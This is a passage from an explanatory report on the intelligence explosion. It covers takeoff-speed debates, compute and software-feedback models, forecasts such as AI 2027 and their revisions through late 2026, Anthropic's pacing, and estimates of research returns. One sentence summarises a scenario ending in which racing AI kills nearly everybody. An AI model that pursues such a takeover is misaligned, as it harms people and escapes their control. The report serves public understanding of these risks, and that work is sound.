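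*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports a December interview in which Altman also revived some of the old details, including nanobots. The interview came closer to Vinge's meaning than anything else these executives have said. Altman couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, and he wanted governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He was in effect proposing to stop short of the Singularity, which Vinge had doubted anybody could do. In 1993 Vinge wrote that all advances in automation would bring such an advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

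## How have forecasters revised the idea since?

While the word "singularity" was out of fashion, people who took Good's argument seriously kept revising it. The popular early version had one machine leaping ahead within days. In the version most forecasters now discuss, several rich companies hand over more and more of their research to AI, and progress speeds up as they do.

### One project or many

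In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the sudden intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected a small team to find a few deep insights, build a machine that could improve itself, and pull so far ahead in days or weeks that nobody could catch up. His main evidence was evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and made of much the same parts, so a few changes in design seem to have made an enormous difference.

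Hanson reasoned from economic history. Growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and a third change of that size would make the world economy double every few weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to take part in the speed-up. He thought intelligence was mostly a vast stock of knowledge and specialised skills, which many firms would accumulate by building, buying and copying. A clever design would help its inventor only until rivals copied it. He also thought that computer copies of scanned human brains would probably arrive before AI designed from scratch.

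Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc, a project that had paid people since 1984 to type everyday facts into a computer. Hanson thought it was at least working on the right problem, while Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless.

Deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, has supported Yudkowsky on design. Nearly all the leading language models use versions of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The networks learn from raw text, and neither Cyc nor brain scanning contributed much. On most other points, progress so far has looked more like what Hanson expected. The transformer needed trillions of words of text and billions of dollars' worth of computing, no small team has pulled far ahead, and several companies have stayed within months of one another. Hanson also expected companies to trade skills in pieces, but they mostly train their own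 models from scratch. None of this settles who was right about the takeoff itself, because people still direct the research.

### What "slow" came to mean

Bostrom's 2014 book sorted takeoffs by length. As AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) replaced these categories with an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

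This is a strange use of the word "slow". Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, and the world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can do anything people can do and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the last few years look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
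|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. In about five years, people living through it would go from a normal economy to one that doubles in a year. If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, total output would rise by only about a third in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

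Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much. A weaker system can also help improve itself, though more slowly, so the self-improvement loop starts early and gradually.

He thought history mostly supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He took the chimpanzee argument more seriously than the others but still found it weak. Chimpanzees are useless at science because evolution never selected them for it, whereas companies select their AI systems for usefulness at every stage.

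Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that regulation and slow-moving customers could keep weaker AI from raising output much, so the economy might change little until far stronger AI appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had objected that people might lose control of events before growth picked up. Both men accept that weaker versions will come first but dispute that these will show up in the economic statistics.

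### Counting compute

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the gradual picture into a model in 2023. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could do all of it. The central quantity is effective compute, which combines the three ways of getting a better training run:

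$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{calculations per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

The model then goes through these steps:

1. Guess how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess was $10^{36}$ operations using the methods of 2020.
2. Guess how much less would be enough for 20 percent of the tasks. He chose 10,000 times less.
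3. Project the three factors forward from their recent growth.
4. As training runs grow, raise the share of tasks that AI can do, and let AI do that share of the work in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms.
5. Feed the faster research, and the extra money that successful AI attracts, back into the three factors.

The model gives a date for each level of automation. If each year spending triples, chips improve by 30 percent and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows almost tenfold a year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap then takes about four years without feedback. Feedback shortens this, and Davidson's median was about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than three months and a 20 percent chance of more than ten years. He expected AI far beyond the human level within about another year.

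This changed what people argued about. In Davidson's model the loop has no starting moment, because AI already speeds up research slightly when it does 1 percent of the work. Anybody who disagrees with the answer can also point to the input they would change. In the example above, reducing the gap from 10,000 to 100 shortens the crossing from four years to two, even without feedback.

But the answer depends largely on the two initial guesses, and nobody could measure either quantity. The figure of $10^{36}$ drew on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, which started from estimates of the brain's computing power, as Moravec had. That figure is about fifty billion times the compute that went into GPT-4, though better algorithms would make up part of the difference.

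### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds AI that is good at AI research, uses that AI to build better AI, and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the companies keep racing and the AI kills nearly everybody. In the other, they slow down in time to prevent this.

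The story came with a supporting model of how fast each milestone would follow the last. The multiplier in the table is how many times faster AI research goes than it would with people alone.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
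| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The authors calculated the gaps between the dates by guessing how long people would need without AI help and dividing by the multiplier. They guessed about 19 years for the step from the second milestone to the third. That step would take nine months at 25 times the normal speed, but it takes only about three months because the multiplier climbs towards 250 on the way. The result is only as reliable as the guess of 19 years, and the authors could not have used data to check whether 19 was a better guess than 60.

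The date of the first milestone rested on more evidence. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the system can complete in 50 percent of attempts. The horizon had been taking several months to double. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before.

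A physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this assumption in June 2025. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many fit into 45 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. A system that needs ten doublings to become a superhuman coder gets there in 29 months, while one that starts a thousand times further back needs twenty and gets there in 40. If the doublings stayed the same length, the two would take 45 and 90 months. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and only weakly on the current state of AI.

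The authors corrected some errors and later replaced the model. They kept using the time horizon for a while, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards, and the answer greatly changes the forecast. The authors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

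Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, without the very large jumps that some people had thought possible. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. Three months later it was mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

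### Normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027*, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the best-known alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but over decades, and objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Narayanan gave an updated version in a talk to AI researchers in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides a technology's progress into four stages: new capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. The last stage is the slowest. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric ones. The gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around machines with their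 own power supply. Narayanan thinks this stage has barely begun for AI, even in software.

He uses software engineering to show why faster work doesn't produce equally faster results. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, delivering it, and answering for it afterwards. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He also reports that the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

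Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and that recursive self-improvement might cause one. So he and *AI 2027* could in principle agree about the world as it is and disagree only about whether such a discontinuity will come. He doubts it will. A company that announces self-improvement might mean only that a model proposed thousands of small changes and kept those that worked, which computer scientists have automated for years. To replace the field's creativity, AI would have to do the work of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Even then, superintelligence wouldn't follow automatically, because a new drug still needs trials that can take 10 to 15 years.

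Narayanan said in the talk that language models seemed nowhere close to finding surprising connections between unrelated fields, but in October OpenAI's solutions did this in mathematics, as Sauer's example showed. His wider claim, that AI is much better at tasks a computer can check, has held up better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a test in which leading AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write it up. Expert reviewers rejected the papers "unambiguously". The three have founded an organisation that will repeat the test as models improve, partly to get early warning of any self-improvement.

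In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of the share of its research work done by AI. Narayanan responded that handing over tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task. People would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks, which would limit the speed of research. This prediction will be easy to test. If he is right, an AI company that automates nearly all its research tasks should see only a moderate speed-up.

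### Who underestimated progress

By October 2026, enough time had passed to compare forecasts with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of several groups, as well as his own, over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

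| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done with 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
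| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd attributes some of his errors to caution about the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. So he often picked a number halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued.

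*AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted. It presented 2027 as the single most likely year, but treated later dates as quite possible. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scores only partly favour those who forecast fast progress. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. AI beat expectations by the most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the rest of the economy has carried on much as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would. The revenue is harder for them to explain, because it means customers are adopting AI much faster than even its enthusiasts expected.

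### November 2026

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On November 10 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. *AI 2027* had predicted that speedup would come five months later than it did. In August even the group's most aggressive model had given it a less than 4 percent chance of happening by then.

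These forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. They will consider that milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The forecasters reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress with no further speed-up gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation chart gives late 2027, and extrapolating from its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The forecasters' full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, and a later date if the runs must also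 match a slower pace in May.

These methods agree quite well, but most of them use information about one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Attributing 80 percent of that to AI gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.5. The low end is roughly where the forecasters put Anthropic in May, and would make November much less surprising. The central estimate is higher than the 1.5 that Narayanan's figures would allow for software engineering, so AI may be able to speed up a larger share of the work in AI research than in software engineering.

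The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in the same weeks. He had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, and now expects it by 2030, possibly in 2027. The results in mathematics persuaded him. He reasons that solving stated problems is only part of a mathematician's job, because mathematicians also want to understand things. AI companies mainly want to know which training recipe works best, and working through possibilities in the same way could give them most of the answer. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

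In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. But he has changed his estimate of how soon automated research will produce something better.

Christiano's change is the most striking, given where he started. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. That would probably be a fast takeoff by his own 2018 test, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled output within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The takeoff could still count as slow if the need to build factories and power stations delayed the one-year doubling by several years. In *On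 Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes much the same world as he might have in 2016.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports several such changes of mind. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Some people moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks many of the new forecasts correct for evidence that people should have taken into account months earlier, and worries that some now overshoot. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, still has a median of 2040 for full automation. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video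 game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed. Naam, who saw no trend towards general AI in 2014, remained a sceptic about the explosion in Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
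| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion that takes AI past every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Explosion that takes AI past every human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their forecasts weren't very far apart. For most of the period since 2008, a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years would have been an extreme forecast, but it is the most cautious one in this table. Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that such forecasts combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. The record since 2025 supports the claim about direction much more firmly than the claim about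 speed and extent.

### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these dates assume that nobody slows down, but on November 30 Anthropic said it would slow down slightly. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He considers stopping altogether neither feasible nor desirable.

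Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if it applied throughout the takeoff, delaying the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

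The wait has a larger effect than its length suggests because it applies again to every new model, but a smaller effect than a pause because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, with a delay of 37 days for the 14-day wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless, as he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and the critical level of ability, which would mean twelve weeks of waiting at 14 days each.

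The two modelled estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. In November, the AI Futures Project was still working out why the pace at Anthropic had differed so much from the model's predictions.

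## Could better AI design speed itself up without new hardware?

Data centres can take years to build, so forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two depend mainly on software. Better algorithms let an AI company get more out of the chips it already has. If AI systems find those algorithms, research could speed up without new hardware.

### How the software loop works

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the process and urge governments to prepare for it. The 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. In outline, the loop runs like this:

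1. AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers, and a company runs many copies of them on its chips.
2. The copies find a better algorithm, such as one that produces the same answers with half the calculation.
3. The same chips can now run twice as many copies. The company can also use better training methods to make each copy more capable.
4. The larger or better workforce finds the next improvement.

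The AI workforce could, from the start, be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers.

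This workforce would then grow as AI became cheaper. The price of reaching a given level of ability with a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and better software accounts for a substantial part of that. At those rates, the same money would buy a hundred times as many AI researchers within about eight months to two years, while the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

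Software improvements can also reach the workforce quickly. A company that finds a cheaper way to run its model can install it on all its machines almost at once, while a better chip design has to wait for factories and construction crews. Some software improvements take longer because the company has to train a new model to use them.

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because the product can do more of the work. A faster chip speeds up some steps in designing the next chip, but people still do the rest. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up more of the process.

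### The equation

Each round of the loop adds workers, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technical progress in a whole economy, and Ord gives it in this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI research, the symbols mean the following:

- $A$ is the efficiency of the software (its algorithmic efficiency), and $dA/dt$ is how fast $A$ is rising.
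- $L$ is the amount of research labour.
- $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- $\lambda$ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they duplicate some of one another's work.
- $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0, the same team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is above 0, the percentage shrinks as the software improves.

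While people do the research, $L$ depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, the amount of labour depends on the compute available for running them, $C$, and on how efficiently they use it. So $L = CA$, and doubling $A$ doubles the workforce. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

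$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If the company adds no compute, only the last term can change. When $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. When they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and when $\lambda$ is smaller, it falls. The condition for acceleration is usually written as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research effort.

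$r$ is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If $r$ is 2, doubling the research doubles efficiency twice, which quadruples the number of researchers. If $r$ is one half, doubling efficiency takes four times as much research but only doubles the number of researchers.

Ord uses the letter $r$ for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, which corresponds to the $p$ in Moravec's equation. Ord's exponent passes 1 at the same point as the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ but usually has a different value. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

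### Three values of r

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1, AI has taken over all the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Later doublings then depend on $r$:

| $r$ | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 20 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 years and 2 months |

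Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With $r$ at 0.7, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. With $r$ at 1, progress is exponential, as in Moore's law. With $r$ at 1.5, the equation gives infinitely many more doublings in the three months after the tenth, which is a mathematical singularity like the one in Solomonoff's equations.

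These figures may overstate the practical importance of the boundary at 1, because they all assume the same starting speed. Handing research over to millions of AI systems could cause a large one-off jump in speed. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of six months, ten doublings with $r$ at 0.7 would take a little over two years, about the same as with $r$ at 1.5 and the slower start. Most people would call that an intelligence explosion even though each doubling took longer than the last. The value of $r$ determines whether the loop eventually speeds up or fades, but it is a much weaker guide to the first year or two.

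### Ideas that get harder to find

The chip industry provides the best-known evidence of diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity everywhere else they looked. This seems very discouraging for self-improving machines, since each generation has to work harder than the last for the same percentage gain.

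But the equation gives a different answer for chips. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which makes $r$ roughly 5. Researchers became about 13 percent less productive with each doubling of density. If $\lambda$ is 1, they would have to become more than 50 percent less productive each time for a loop to fade.

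An $r$ of 5 for chips is too high to use as a guide to AI software, because the chip industry's research spending also paid for equipment, and spending on people alone would have achieved less. The same kind of calculation for the productivity of the American economy gives an $r$ of only about a third. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether AI research has an $r$ above or below 1.

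Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used a similar argument against Kurzweil in 2011. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain by 2045, the argument goes, because researchers have only begun to understand it.

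The complexity brake corresponds to a value of $\beta$ above zero in the equation, which nearly everybody in this debate accepts. Allen and Greaves gave good reasons to expect a brake but didn't measure how strong it was compared with the effect of adding researchers. Companies then built general-purpose AI without first understanding the brain, so brain science, where the brake looked strongest, mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected.

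The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different objection in a *New Yorker* essay of March 2021, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". One of his main points was that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. Chollet's essay had taken a similar view. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply from the following month, mostly accepts this point but disputes Chiang's conclusion.

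This is a good objection to a lone program that rewrites its own code. It has less force against the software loop, because $L$ stands for a whole workforce. Jones's equation originally modelled a civilisation improving its own technology, and millions of AI researchers who share their results would look more like a scientific community than one clever individual. But copies of the same model could have the same ideas and blind spots, so a million of them might add much less than a million different people, which would mean a low $\lambda$ in the equation.

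Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly also bears on $r$. *The Singularity is not coming* says this happens despite exponential growth in the number of scientists, and concludes that a self-improving AI would stagnate. That conclusion depends largely on how progress is measured. Moore's law is linear if one counts doublings, but over forty years those doublings made chips about a million times as dense. Linear progress is compatible with an $r$ above 1 if a major discovery in physics is like a doubling, but Chollet's conclusion is much more plausible if each discovery adds a fixed amount to what people can do. It is hard to see how anybody could settle which is right for science in general.

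In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim relies on unsupported assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

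The fall in each researcher's productivity compounds, and so does the growth in the number of researchers, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers but makes each one 10 percent less productive. After ten doublings, each is about a third as productive as at first, but there are 1,024 times as many, so software improves at about 360 times the original percentage rate. If each doubling instead makes them 60 percent less productive, software improves at only about a tenth of the original rate after ten doublings.

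Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Reaching intelligence orders of magnitude beyond the human level could take many doublings, and $r$ would have to stay high enough through most of them. It can't stay above 1 forever, because software efficiency has limits, and nobody knows how far away they are. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that answers recent philosophical critics, defends a weaker idea of the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. A loop that accelerates for five doublings and then fades could meet that definition but fall well short of the claim Thorstad attacks.

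### Estimates of r

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on $r$ in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up model that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden let $r$ vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range runs from feedback that fades almost immediately to feedback that causes an explosion.

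In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced new estimates of $r$ for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. For each field, they compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which stood in for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

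The highest estimate was for language models, with a 90 percent credible interval of about 1.07 to 3.21. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the true value lies in that range. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38 and end above 2. An explosion looks quite likely on these numbers, but the data can't rule out a feedback loop that fades.

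Ho and Whitfill pointed out weaknesses in this method themselves. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, language models use "residual connections", which carry information past a layer of the network unchanged, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision research. The measure of output is weak too, because they had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume steady progress, though reasoning models may have sped progress up.

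They also tried measuring research effort by what OpenAI put into it between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and the number of staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software improved about threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, because it made up about two thirds of research spending. If staff get the other third, these figures give

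$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}(1.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.85)} \approx 0.96$$

where each number is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. So $r$ for language models is about 1.9 if one counts papers, and just under 1 if one counts OpenAI's staff and computers. The second measure has a similar flaw to the first. It leaves out academic research, which OpenAI has often drawn on and which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher. Still, when two reasonable ways of measuring the same thing fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the estimates don't deserve much confidence.

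Chan and colleagues list further reasons why $r$ could be higher or lower than these estimates. The historical data come from years when compute was also growing very fast, and some software improvements depend on that growth. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Crediting all of this progress to research effort would overestimate $r$ for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill show that under one standard assumption about the need for compute in experiments, only a third of $r$ counts towards the loop, which puts all their estimates below 1.

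However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the first stage of training, including better tools for the model to use. They also count a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary ones. If one brilliant researcher can do something that no number of mediocre researchers could, gains in ability are worth more than the estimates imply.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would help with some of this. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much progress each group makes. Another would measure how much of the past improvement came from better data rather than better algorithms. These would be much more informative than another count of papers, although only a few companies can afford to test whether the results hold in the largest training runs.

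### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates from papers to calculate how fast progress might accelerate once AI does all the research:

1. Averaging over the three fields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$.
2. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.
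3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training.
5. Adding up the nine doublings gives

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The software would be about 500 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 14 times if efficiency had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

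In the first step, the average $\lambda$ is 1.40, although in Jones's model it is at most 1 because extra researchers get in one another's way. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Researchers in a young field may help one another that much, but the figure could also be high because the paper counts pick up the effects of growing compute. The speed of the loop depends heavily on $\lambda$, even when $r$ is fixed. With the same $r$, the 17 months would become about 23 if $\lambda$ were 1, and 44 if it were 0.5.

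The calculation also assumes, as Chan and colleagues state, that compute and data impose no limits and that $r$ stays constant. Even if both assumptions hold, the result is close to the point where the equation breaks down, because infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may not hold for an enormous research workforce, because some problems have to be solved in order.

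The assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months may be too cautious. It means that the automated workforce starts at today's pace, which thousands of people set with AI help. Twenty million expert AI researchers might well start faster.

The assumption that $L = CA$ is harder to judge. It makes good sense if $A$ measures the efficiency of running a model, because halving the computation a model needs lets the same hardware run twice as many copies. But the estimates of $r$ use training efficiency. Improving that gives a company a more capable model for the same compute, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable".

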